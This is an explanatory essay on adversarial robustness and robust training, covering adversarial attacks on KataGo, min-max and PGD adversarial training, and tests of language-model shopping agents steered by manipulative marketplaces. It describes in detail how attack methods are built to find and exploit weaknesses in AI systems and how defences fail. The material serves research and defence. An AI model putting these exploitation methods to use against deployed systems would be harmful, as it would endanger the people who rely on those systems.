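# Robust Training and Adversarial Defence in Safety-Critical AI, from Trading to Autonomous Driving

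## Capability, robustness and reliability: the claim and the terms

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep working correctly when somebody chooses its inputs to make it fail. The best-known failures come from image recognition, where a change too small for a person to see can make an otherwise accurate classifier mistake one object for another. Researchers have since found comparable weaknesses in voice assistants, malware detectors, game-playing programs and language models. Robust training tries to remove such weaknesses during training, usually by attacking the model and training it on the attacks. Adversarial defence is broader and also includes measures around the finished model, such as filters and monitors. Robustness matters most in safety-critical systems, whose failure can kill or injure people or cause very large losses.

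In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program that beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go-playing program, even though their own program lost to human amateurs. They concluded that "improvements in capabilities do not always translate into adequate robustness". They warned that similar failures in automated trading or autonomous vehicles could have dire consequences, and called for investment in robust training and adversarial defence so that models reach the reliability that safety-critical systems need.

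That conclusion contains three claims, each needing different evidence. The first is that capability does not guarantee robustness. One clear counterexample establishes this, and the Go result is one, though it does not show how closely capability and robustness are usually related. The second is that safety-critical systems need adversarial defences, which depends on who would attack them and how many of their failures come from attacks. The third is that such defences can deliver the reliability required. Wang and colleagues offered this more as a research programme than as a finding, and their own results support it least, because after further training their attacker again won many games against a KataGo whose developers had trained it to resist.

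Capability is how well a system performs on average over the inputs it normally meets. Robustness is how well it performs on the worst inputs it could meet within stated limits. Reliability is how rarely it fails in actual use, whatever the cause. A system can do well on any of these and badly on another. A car's vision model might read 99.9% of ordinary road signs correctly but misread nearly all of them once someone adds the right stickers. The car could still drive for years without a sign-related crash if nobody adds any. Another model might read every stickered sign correctly, and its car could still crash because of a bug in the braking software. When Wang and colleagues presented the Go work at a machine-learning conference, they argued that being superhuman most of the time does not matter for self-driving cars or automated traders if the systems can still fail catastrophically some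 of the time. They are right about the stakes, but the Go work does not show how often such systems would fail in actual use, which is a question about reliability.

### Why capability might bring robustness

There are decent arguments for the hope that AI systems will become robust simply by becoming more capable. An attack needs an error to exploit, and a more competent model makes fewer errors. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, where several of the Go researchers work, describes this hope as a common assumption among AI safety researchers. The essay grants that capability often helps, for instance that pre-training makes image classifiers harder to attack. A human-level system might also have learned to represent the world about as well as people do, in which case it should be no easier to fool than they are.

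Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo learned by playing against itself (self-play), so it trained against an opponent that exploited its mistakes. It also searches through possible continuations before it moves, which can help it avoid blunders. Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can exploit. However, the proof covers only the idealised procedure. Practical self-play can cycle through strategies that each beat one rival and lose to another, as in rock-paper-scissors.

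Measurements on language models since then suggest only a weak tendency for more capable models to be more robust. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) compared models' scores on a standard capability test with their resistance to attacks collected in a public competition. Capability accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), and developers' effort on defences seemed to matter far more. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) likewise found that larger models are not consistently more robust without explicit safety training.

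*Bigger Is Safer* (2026) makes the best case for the other side. It derives a link between a model's capacity and its robustness when it learns a task from examples in its prompt, and tests this on 21 pretrained language models by flipping the labels on some of those examples. Models that scored below 70% on the unaltered task had almost no robustness at any size, which makes sense because a model cannot be robust at a task it cannot do. Among the rest, robustness rose with capacity, at least between models of similar design. This is a rough check of the theory, since label-flipping does not match the theory's definition of an attack.

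Such gains do not guarantee robustness, as tests of shopping agents show. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) had AI agents buy products in simulated online marketplaces, both with neutral presentation and with ordinary commercial steering such as sponsored placement, urgency cues and charges that appear late. In a general store with about 70 products per task, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product for the user in 51.7% of steered attempts with little reasoning and 90.0% with long reasoning. Two less capable models of the same generation did so in 11.7% and 0% of steered attempts with little reasoning, so robustness rose with capability in this store. When the researchers enlarged the catalogue to 2,112 products, GPT-5.6-Sol with long reasoning still chose correctly in 90.0% of neutral attempts but in none of the 50 steered ones, because it stopped each time on the first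 of 88 result pages.

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten current models on tasks in which information had been removed, added or falsified. On average, the three most capable models lost less than half as much performance as the others. But with only ten models, the overall correlation between capability and robustness was not statistically significant, and two DeepSeek models one point apart on a capability index lost 4.4% and 46.6% of their score on the same benchmark. A capability score is therefore a poor substitute for testing a system's robustness directly.

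### Necessary but not sufficient

In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, FAR.AI researchers Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) state the second claim more carefully. They call adversarial robustness a "necessary (though not sufficient)" condition for deploying AI safely in environments with adversaries, and note that AI already operates in such environments, including algorithmic trading, computer intrusion detection and the analysis of intelligence data.

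Adversarial robustness is necessary for reliability because an adversary does not choose inputs at random. A trading model that errs in one market situation in a million may be tolerable if that situation only arises by chance, but a rival who can produce it at will can make the model err as often as is profitable. Robustness is not sufficient because a system can resist every attack its designers thought of and still fail through bad data, a programming error or a badly chosen goal.

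The claim depends heavily on the words "with adversaries". In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) list misread road signs among the standard examples of an attack, but note in a footnote that real adversaries may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars. Manipulating a trading algorithm, by contrast, pays directly. The same level of robustness may therefore be indispensable on an exchange but contribute little to safety on a road.

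Whether anyone can meet the condition is also uncertain. The 2023 FAR.AI essay gave a 35% chance that nobody ever solves adversarial robustness, even if solving it only requires that attackers cannot, in practice, cause a catastrophe.

### Threat models and attacks

"The worst input" has no meaning without a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. In the Go work, the attacker wanted to win and could only place stones or pass, like any player. Gleave (2020), in *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning*, pointed out that other drivers can influence what a car's camera sees but cannot add noise to arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear.

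*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, classifies attackers by how much they know about the system. A white-box attacker has full knowledge, including of the training data and design. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's inner workings but may be able to send inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker falls between the two. Usage varies in borderline cases. Wang and colleagues called their access gray-box because they could run KataGo's network on any position but could not read its weights, the numbers set by training. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, a rule cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. The rule makes sense because secrets leak, and a defence that withstands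 a well-informed attacker will also withstand one who knows less.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or chosen to make a model err. Much of the literature uses the term more narrowly, for a slightly changed copy of an input that the model had handled correctly. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that defences against such small changes mostly address toy games unconnected to any real security concern. Their counterexample is a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and wants to evade an automatic copyright filter. The pirate's changes can be visible, because viewers will tolerate cropping, a thick border or a refilmed television screen as long as they can watch the fight.

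Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change model is highly limited and fits real threats badly. They defend it as a minimum test because a system that fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against an attacker with more freedom, but they accept that success against tiny changes proves nothing further. A good score is therefore of little use to the operator of a car or a trading desk until somebody shows that real attackers would keep to the same limits.

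Carlini and colleagues consider tests of a defence to be of very limited use unless they include an adaptive attack, which is one designed anew against the system with the defence in place. Many attacks follow the model's gradients, which indicate how each small change to the input would affect the error. A defence can scramble those gradients so that the standard attack fails, even though the inputs that fool the model still exist. An attacker who knows this can find them another way. By 2019 most published defences had quickly failed when tested this way.

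A successful attack proves that a model has a weakness, but a failed attack is little evidence that the model is robust. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains this using upper and lower bounds on robustness. If a strong attack breaks a model on 40% of inputs, the model's true robustness is at most 60%, and a better attack may reduce that figure. Only certified robustness, a mathematical proof that covers every allowed change to the input, gives a lower bound.

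### Random noise and chosen changes

Engineers often test a system by feeding it many varied or noisy inputs and counting the failures. This measures average-case performance and can miss the worst case. As Carlini and colleagues explain, if a system fails on one random input in a billion, a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting even one failure. The gap between performance under random noise and under deliberate attack is wider still.

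A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 inputs, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products to get a score, and decides by whether the score is above or below zero. Suppose every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and each input changes by 8/255, which is eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary digital image.

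An attacker who wants a higher score raises each input that has a positive weight and lowers each input that has a negative one. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the pushes add up:

$$3{,}072 \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

Now let a coin toss decide the direction of each change. The changes are as large as before, but about half of them push up and half push down, so most of the effect cancels. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of inputs:

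$$\sqrt{3{,}072} \times 0.01 \times \frac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

The chosen changes move the score about 55 times as far as random ones, a factor of roughly the square root of 3,072. Suppose the classifier gives an image a score of 0.5. The attacker can lower it by more than enough to flip the decision. Random changes have less than a one in 10<sup>179</sup> chance of flipping it, so no feasible amount of noise testing at this strength would reveal the weakness.

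The argument comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), who noted in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes to enough inputs can add up to one large change in the output. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) found a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs to be at least 15 times more robust to random noise than to chosen changes. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, then proved a more general form of the square-root rule. With *d* inputs, random noise must be about √*d* times as large as the smallest chosen change to alter the decision. The rule extends to non-linear classifiers if the boundary between their classes does not bend too sharply, and it matched their measurements on the deep networks of the day.

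Goodfellow and colleagues also tried random noise as a defence. Their network for reading handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of attacked images. Two versions trained on random noise of the same size as the attack had similar error rates, 86.2% and 90.4%. Training on attacked images brought the rate down to 17.9%.

The linear example does not settle why deep networks fail. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined how real networks behave along the line from a normal image to its attacked version. If the linear explanation held, a network would act like a linear classifier along that line, but the networks were markedly less linear there than in random directions. The example's practical lesson still holds, because good behaviour under random noise is very weak evidence of good behaviour under attack.

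### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for the model with the smallest average error on its data. Adversarial training looks for the model with the smallest average error after an attacker has done the worst permitted thing to each example. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this into a single formula. In slightly simplified notation it reads

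$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}}\, L\big(f_{\theta}(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

Here *x* is an input, such as an image, *y* is its correct label, and 𝔼 is the average over all such pairs that the data could supply. The model *f*<sub>θ</sub> has parameters θ, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The attacker adds a change δ to the input, chosen from a set 𝒮 of allowed changes, such as all those that alter no pixel value by more than 8/255. The model's answer to the changed input is *f*<sub>θ</sub>(*x* + δ), and the loss *L* measures how far that answer is from the correct label.

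For each example, the inner "max" finds the allowed change δ that raises the model's loss most, as an attacker would. The outer "min" then finds the parameters that keep the resulting average loss as low as possible, which is the trainer's job. Removing the inner "max" and δ leaves ordinary training.

If the loss under the worst allowed change is small, then by definition no allowed change fools the model. Mądry and colleagues presented this as the formula's main attraction, because it would protect against a whole class of attacks, whereas earlier defences had aimed at particular ones. This protection has three limits. First, it covers only the changes in 𝒮, so a model that withstands shifts of 8/255 per pixel may still be fooled by a rotated image or a sticker. Second, the outer average is taken over ordinary examples, so a low value can hide a few inputs on which the model remains easy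 to fool. Third, the inner maximum is easy to find only in simple cases, such as the linear classifier above, where the attacker pushes every input against its weight. For a deep network, nobody can normally compute the maximum exactly, so training relies on approximate attacks, and the model learns to resist the attacks that the procedure happens to find.

The formula fits games and markets only loosely. An opponent there acts over many turns rather than slightly changing an input, so 𝒮 becomes the set of everything an opponent could do. Nobody can write down or search that set, so developers train the system against opponents they generate and hope these resemble the ones it will meet.

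### Attackers, shifts and faults

Min-max training includes an attacker, but many failures of real systems don't involve one. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a system receives in use and those it was trained on. A driving model trained on dry roads may have to handle snow, or a trading model trained on data from calm years may have to handle a panic. Nobody selects these inputs to cause an error, and they can differ from the training data much more than the inputs in a small-change attack. The altered tasks that Xu and colleagues gave their ten models were similar, with missing, superfluous or wrong information and no attacker. Average performance fell by 21.8% on one benchmark and 26.4% on the other. In the failures they examined closely, all from one model, the agent rarely questioned the altered information.

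Ordinary software faults are a further category, in which the learned model may work correctly while the code around it sends an order twice, drops a sensor reading or runs an outdated version. Vassilev and colleagues exclude from adversarial machine learning the design and implementation flaws that cause failures without an adversary. Discussions of AI risk do not always separate such faults from failures of the learned model. Gleave's 2020 article opens its case for robust learned systems with the $460 million that Knight Capital lost through automated trading, but a botched software update caused that loss, and no attacker or learned model was involved.

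Some cases are borderline. The marketplaces in Li and colleagues' work are designed to steer the shopper on behalf of a seller whose interests differ from the buyer's, but not to break the agent. A defence that scans for malicious instructions would therefore find none.

The cause of a failure matters because different causes need different remedies. Adversarial training will not repair a faulty update, and a careful release procedure will not prevent errors caused by a manipulated road sign. If shifts and faults cause nine in ten of a system's failures, even a perfect defence against attackers would prevent only the remaining tenth.

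Carlini and colleagues give a reason to attack one's own system even when no one else is likely to attack it. If a determined adversary cannot make a system fail, that is strong evidence that it will not fail by chance either, and random testing cannot provide such evidence. The inference holds for conditions that the adversary could have produced. A model can withstand attacks that change each pixel by up to eight brightness steps and still fail to detect the road when heavy snow covers the camera lens, because snow changes the image by far more than that.

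## Superhuman Go programs and three attempts to defend them

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. The game has about 10<sup>172</sup> possible positions, so nobody can compute perfect play and every Go program must have weaknesses. Robustness depends on how hard those weaknesses are to find and remove.

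### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo, which David Wu published in 2019, combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and returns probabilities for the next move and an estimate of each player's chance of winning. The search plays out the more promising moves and the replies to them, and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before it moves.

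In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes KataGo's training as a feedback loop. The network plays better with search than without it, so KataGo plays many games against itself with search, and training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose. The improved network then makes the search stronger, and the process repeats. KataGo trains only on games against itself, some of which start from hand-picked positions.

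Wang and colleagues estimated that the strongest network of 2022, without search, played like a weak professional, and that it played better than any human once it used more than about 128 visits per move. At 512 visits, its rating was more than 600 points above the top human player's, which corresponds to winning about 97% of games.

Go should be one of the easier places to build a robust system. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that Go programs far exceed human ability and that an attacker can only make legal moves. The game is also adversarial, so learning to resist an opponent need not conflict with learning to play well.

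### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues trained their adversary by a method they call victim-play. The adversary played many games against a copy of KataGo whose network stayed fixed, and learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. In self-play, KataGo looks ahead as if its opponent chooses moves the same way it does, whereas the adversary used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

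An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program and learn little. The researchers therefore started it against early, weak versions of KataGo and switched to a stronger version or a longer search whenever the adversary won often enough. The adversary's network was small, needing about one forty-eighth of the computation that KataGo's network needed to evaluate a position.

The first weakness found in KataGo looks almost like a technicality. The adversary secured a corner of the board and left some stones inside the much larger area that KataGo controlled. KataGo, playing without search, then passed. The adversary also passed, ending the game, and won on points because its stray stones prevented KataGo's area from counting. Human players would normally have agreed that those stones were dead and removed them. But KataGo had trained under the computer rules used in these games,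 and the researchers had switched off its options for human-style scoring. This pass attack won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

Wang and colleagues stopped the attack with a hand-written rule that forbade KataGo to pass while the outcome was still open. The adversary then lost all 1,000 games. But the rule also created a weakness. In some Go positions, whichever player moves first loses stones, and the rule forced KataGo to move when it should have passed. Another adversary learned to set up such positions.

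When the researchers repeated the main attack against the patched program, they found a much more serious weakness. In the cyclic attack, the adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones. These surrounding stones join into a ring, which the adversary surrounds from outside and eventually captures, usually deciding the game. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, as an amateur would. But its network typically puts KataGo's chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

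Wu says in the interview that the network relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups but fail for rings. A group is safe if it has two "eyes", which are enclosed empty points that the opponent cannot fill. One rule of thumb for telling a real eye from a false one is to check who holds the points diagonally next to it, but in a ring, an eye that fails this check may still be real. Rings are rare in self-play, so training seldom corrects such errors.

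The cyclic adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search, 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits, and 72% of 50 games when KataGo used ten million. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, or 10% by Tseng and colleagues' later estimate. An earlier version with half as much training won 94% of games against the patched program at 4,096 visits.

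Yet the adversary plays Go badly and loses to amateurs. It can beat KataGo because it only needs to reach a position that KataGo misjudges. Amateurs don't make the same mistake. They capture the stones inside the ring, and the adversary has few other ways to win. Some researchers had expected such rock-paper-scissors patterns to fade among strong players of games like Go, which would have made self-play safer as programs improved. The adversary's wins show that a program can beat every strong player and still lose to a weak one that exploits a specific misjudgement.

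People can use the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert among the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without computer help. He even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against the Go programs ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. This may be a greater security concern than the adversary's win rate, because an attacker can find a weakness in an open program and exploit it in a closed one whose network they can't access.

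### Hand-made positions and the gift attack

Wu responded in December 2022 with a mild form of adversarial training. He started 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games from hand-written positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. Using a slightly different cyclic attack, it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

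Tseng and colleagues tested the strongest network from the end of 2023, which had received a full year of this training. They wanted a robust program to avoid losing blunders that a human wouldn't make, and not to lose reliably to an adversary trained with little compute. The limit on compute matters because anyone can win half the games against a program by training an equally good one. An adversary that wins as often with much less compute must be exploiting a specific weakness.

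The 2023 network missed both goals. A cyclic adversary that had been trained further won 65% of games against it at 4,096 visits, having used a total of 13% as much computation as KataGo. This adversary built nearly the same shape inside the ring every time, whereas the original had varied its attacks. The researchers suspect that the defence had narrowed the range of attacks that worked.

They also trained an adversary from an early version that had not yet discovered rings, hoping it would find a different attack. It found the gift attack, in which KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. Normally KataGo could take one stone back, but here doing so would recreate an earlier position of the whole board, which the rules forbid, so a group of the adversary's stones that would otherwise be lost survives. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that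 marks the moves the rule forbids. A year of training on rings did not protect KataGo from the gift adversary, which had used 6% as much computation as KataGo and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

In February 2024 Wu added positions from both new attacks to KataGo's training. By May the cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues then trained one more cyclic adversary, which built larger, oblong rings. It used 9% as much total computation as the May network and won 75% of games against it at 4,096 visits.

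### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Hand-made positions cover only the attacks somebody has already noticed. Tseng and colleagues therefore automated the process. Starting from the undefended 2022 network, they trained KataGo against an adversary, trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. During its own training, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength.

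Each defence worked well against the adversary it had trained on. At 256 visits KataGo soon won more than 95% of those games, and it kept beating the adversaries from earlier rounds. It rarely reached 100%, though, which is a poor result against an opponent that amateurs can beat.

The final program did much worse against adversaries it had not met. The researchers trained the last adversary once more, and it won 59% of games at 4,096 visits. Counting all its earlier rounds, its training used 26% as much computation as the defended program's. Two other adversaries, trained without access to the intermediate versions of KataGo, used 5% and 9% as much. They won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits.

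All of these adversaries used cyclic attacks, which differed in the size and location of the ring and in the stones inside it. A human player who can beat one of these attacks can almost certainly beat the rest. KataGo had learned to handle the variants it had encountered without learning the general idea behind them.

The defence also made the program weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the final program lost 66% of its games to the undefended network it started from, though it was still far stronger than any human. The researchers had accepted such a loss of strength in advance, and a different mix of training games might reduce it.

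### A transformer in place of the convolutional network

The vulnerability may have come from the type of network. KataGo and the other vulnerable programs had probably all used convolutional networks, which build up their evaluation of the board from small neighbourhoods. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn to judge whether a group is safe using a local test that fails on large rings. A vision transformer can relate distant parts of the board directly, so it might avoid the error.

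Tseng and colleagues trained a transformer-based program from scratch by self-play. They estimated that it matched the best human players at 32,768 visits and surpassed them at 65,536. A version set up for online play won two of three games against professionals.

The original adversary won 2.5% of games against this program at 512 visits, despite never having played it before. After further training, the adversary won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program by hand, and found this attack the easiest of the newer cyclic attacks to carry out.

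The transformer made the same kind of mistake on much smaller boards, which suggests that the problem was not simply that its 16 layers were too few to follow a ring across a full-sized board. In one position on an 11 by 11 board, it estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9% with 512 visits, although Black was winning. When the researchers changed a single stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%, which was about right.

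As the transformer grew stronger during training, it became more vulnerable to the original adversary, and so did a convolutional program that the researchers trained for comparison. Wang and colleagues had seen something similar, as the adversary that beat KataGo's latest network did poorly against a very early one. For this weakness, at least, greater capability came with less robustness. The transformer became vulnerable at a somewhat higher playing strength than the convolutional program, so switching to a transformer may have helped slightly.

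Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, alternated convolutional and transformer layers and tested the network on 24 recorded games of the original cyclic adversary. The measured probability of a successful attack fell from 70.44% with a purely convolutional network to 23.91%. But the test did not include an adversary trained against the new network, which the KataGo experiments had already shown is harder to stop than a recorded attack.

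### What search buys

Search is a better defence against threats that are fewer moves away. In the gift attack, the adversary punishes KataGo's mistake within a few moves, and the adversary's win rate drops sharply beyond about 1,024 visits. In a cyclic attack, KataGo's decisive mistake can come almost any number of moves before the capture. The network also guides the search, so KataGo may spend few visits on threats that the network underrates.

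This helps explain why search did so little against the original cyclic adversary. Increasing the number of visits from 4,096 to ten million, a factor of about 2,400, only reduced the adversary's win rate from 97% to 72%. At that setting, a single move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware, which is too long for most systems that act in real time.

Tseng and colleagues compared this with how much extra search a program needs to beat a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Extra search helped less against their strongest adversaries, which amateurs can beat, than against the superhuman copy.

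### Self-play as the suspected cause

Since changing the network did not remove the weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, though they do not rule out a more general limitation of deep learning. A program that plays only itself faces an opponent with the same habits and blind spots. If it can't exploit a ring, its training games won't teach it to defend one. Training can then produce habits that work only against the program itself.

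A lack of examples cannot be the whole explanation, because new variants still beat the program after the nine rounds of adversarial training had supplied many games with rings. In the interview with Go Magic, Wu says that people usually grasp the idea after a few examples, whereas a network seems to need examples of most of the possible combinations. There are too many combinations to cover, because rings vary in size, in their eyes, in the number of empty points around them and in the fights nearby.

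Self-play will remain a plausible but unproven cause of the programs' vulnerability until someone trains a strong Go program by another method and attacks it in the same way. Both groups of researchers suggest training against a varied population of opponents. They also mention methods that approximate unexploitable play more directly, which have produced strong programs for poker and the board game Stratego.

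### Two readings of the defences

These results give some reason for hope. Training stopped nearly every attack the defenders knew about. Over the nine rounds, the defence took 282 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), while the attacks took 5,114, about eighteen times as many. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a fully robust program. Some new attacks also became harder to find. The two adversaries without access to the intermediate versions stopped improving before they could win often at 4,096 visits.

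The less hopeful reading is that no defence removed the cyclic weakness. Even at 65,536 visits, each defended program lost a substantial share of its games to a new cyclic adversary:

| Defended program | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's total training, as a share of the program's | Final stage of that training alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 (hand-made positions) | 27% | 13% | 3.3% |
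| KataGo, May 2024 (more such positions) | 56% | 9% | 0.7% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 42% | 26% | 3.6% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 467% | 73% |

The total includes the compute used to train the older adversaries from which each new one started. An attacker who already has an older adversary needs only the compute for the final stage. The transformer's percentages are high because its training was short, at 563 GPU-days compared with 41,511 for KataGo's May 2024 network, so they are not evidence that it was hard to beat.

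The May 2024 results are evidence against the idea that more adversarial training steadily increases the compute needed for an attack. Adapting an older adversary to the May network took 293 GPU-days, compared with 1,098 for the December 2023 network. Tseng and colleagues attribute the difference to a slow training schedule and bad luck in the earlier run, rather than to the earlier network being harder to exploit. Either way, after five more months of adversarial training, attacking KataGo still did not take much compute.

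Computation also matters less once somebody has found an attack, because an expert may be able to use it without a computer. After studying the adversary with the large rings, Pelrine used its method to beat the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. The more intricate attack that researchers had originally trained against that network took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits.

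I think the less hopeful reading fits the evidence better, with one reservation about the threat model.

The attackers could query KataGo's network freely and play unlimited games against a program that never changed. A developer who watches for strange games and updates the program quickly would be harder to beat, and Tseng and colleagues propose studying such defences. Wu's February 2024 update shows that patches work against known attacks. But a patch comes after the first losses, and while those are acceptable in a board game, they may not be in a system where a single failure can kill someone.

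KataGo has continued to improve since these experiments. Wu says in the interview that it now correctly evaluates the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, but he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved". In summer 2026 KataGo adopted its own transformer networks. AI Sensei, a Go analysis service, reports that their analysis is significantly stronger and that they misread complicated fights less often. These gains in capability may not extend to games against newly trained adversaries, given the earlier transformer's 78% loss rate.

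## Image classifiers: what a decade of adversarial training achieved

The defended Go programs kept losing to attacks their training had not covered. Image classification should be an easier test of adversarial training, because researchers can state exactly what the attacker may do. The attacker may usually change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8/255, the same eight brightness steps as in the linear example above. A computer can search these changes fairly thoroughly, and researchers have trained models against them since 2017.

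The longest-running test uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as airplanes, cats and trucks. Each photograph is only 32 by 32 pixels. Models learn from 50,000 of the photographs, and researchers test them on the other 10,000. The best ordinary classifiers get 99.5% of the test images right, but that accuracy offers no protection against attack. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network that classified 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and none of the attacked ones.

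### Projected gradient descent

Adversarial training needs an attack that finds a change close to the worst one allowed and runs fast enough to repeat on every training image. The usual choice is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry and colleagues used with their min-max formula.

PGD starts by adding a small random change to the image. It then computes the gradient of the model's loss and moves every colour value one fixed step in the direction that makes the error larger. If a step takes a value beyond the limit, PGD moves it back to the limit, and this is the "projection" in the name. The procedure then computes a new gradient at the changed image and repeats. In symbols, each step is

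$$\delta^{t} = \mathrm{proj}_{\mathcal{S}}\Big(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_{\delta}\, L(f_{\theta}(x+\delta^{t-1}),\, y)\big)\Big)$$

where δ<sup>t</sup> is the change after *t* steps, α is the step size and proj<sub>𝒮</sub> moves the change back into the allowed set 𝒮. The sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient, so every value moves equally far.

Suppose a pixel's red value is 100 on the 256-level scale, the random start raises it to 103, and the step size is two levels. If the gradient keeps pointing towards more red, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which PGD cuts back to the limit of 108. If the gradient later reverses because the other pixels have changed, the value goes down to 106. The attack of Goodfellow and colleagues takes only one step, so it cannot adjust to such a reversal.

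To train with PGD, developers attack each batch of images using the model's current parameters, then adjust the parameters to reduce the error on the attacked images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) used ten attack steps of 2/255 each, and calculated that a training step then takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

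Single-step attacks need much less compute than longer attacks, but training with them can suddenly collapse. The model learns to resist the single step and loses its resistance to longer attacks. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), the strongest low-compute method collapsed in half of its runs. With a safeguard against collapse, all four runs succeeded, and a small network reached 50.45% robust accuracy.

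### The TRADES loss

In 2019 Hongyang Zhang and colleagues divided a model's errors on attacked images into two kinds. Either the model already misclassified the image before the attack, or it classified the image correctly but was so close to a different answer that a small change flipped it. The best network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained correctly classified 93.68% of ordinary test images and 73.71% of attacked ones. Of its 2,629 errors on the 10,000 attacked images, 632 were therefore on images it misclassified even without an attack, and the attack caused the other 1,997.

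Zhang and colleagues' method, TRADES, gives each kind of error its own term in the training objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_{\theta}(x),\, y\big) + \beta\, \max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} D\big(f_{\theta}(x),\, f_{\theta}(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. In the second, *D* measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change when an attacker alters the image. This term doesn't use the correct label, so it penalises a model for changing its answer, whether or not the original answer was right. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms. When β is zero, only ordinary training remains, and a higher β usually raises robust accuracy but lowers ordinary accuracy. Bartoldson and colleagues set it to 5.

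Accuracy and robustness conflict because some patterns in an image, such as faint textures, help identify the object but are easy for an attacker to alter. A model that relies on them is more accurate on ordinary images but less robust under attack.

### Defences that only seemed to work

Most proposed defences other than adversarial training failed against adaptive attacks, some because they had only scrambled the gradients that PGD follows. One defence, k-WTA, kept only the largest signals in each layer of the network and set the rest to zero. Other researchers later found that this obstructed the gradients, as Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and colleagues used new adaptive attacks to break many defences whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks, often ones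 that were too weak.

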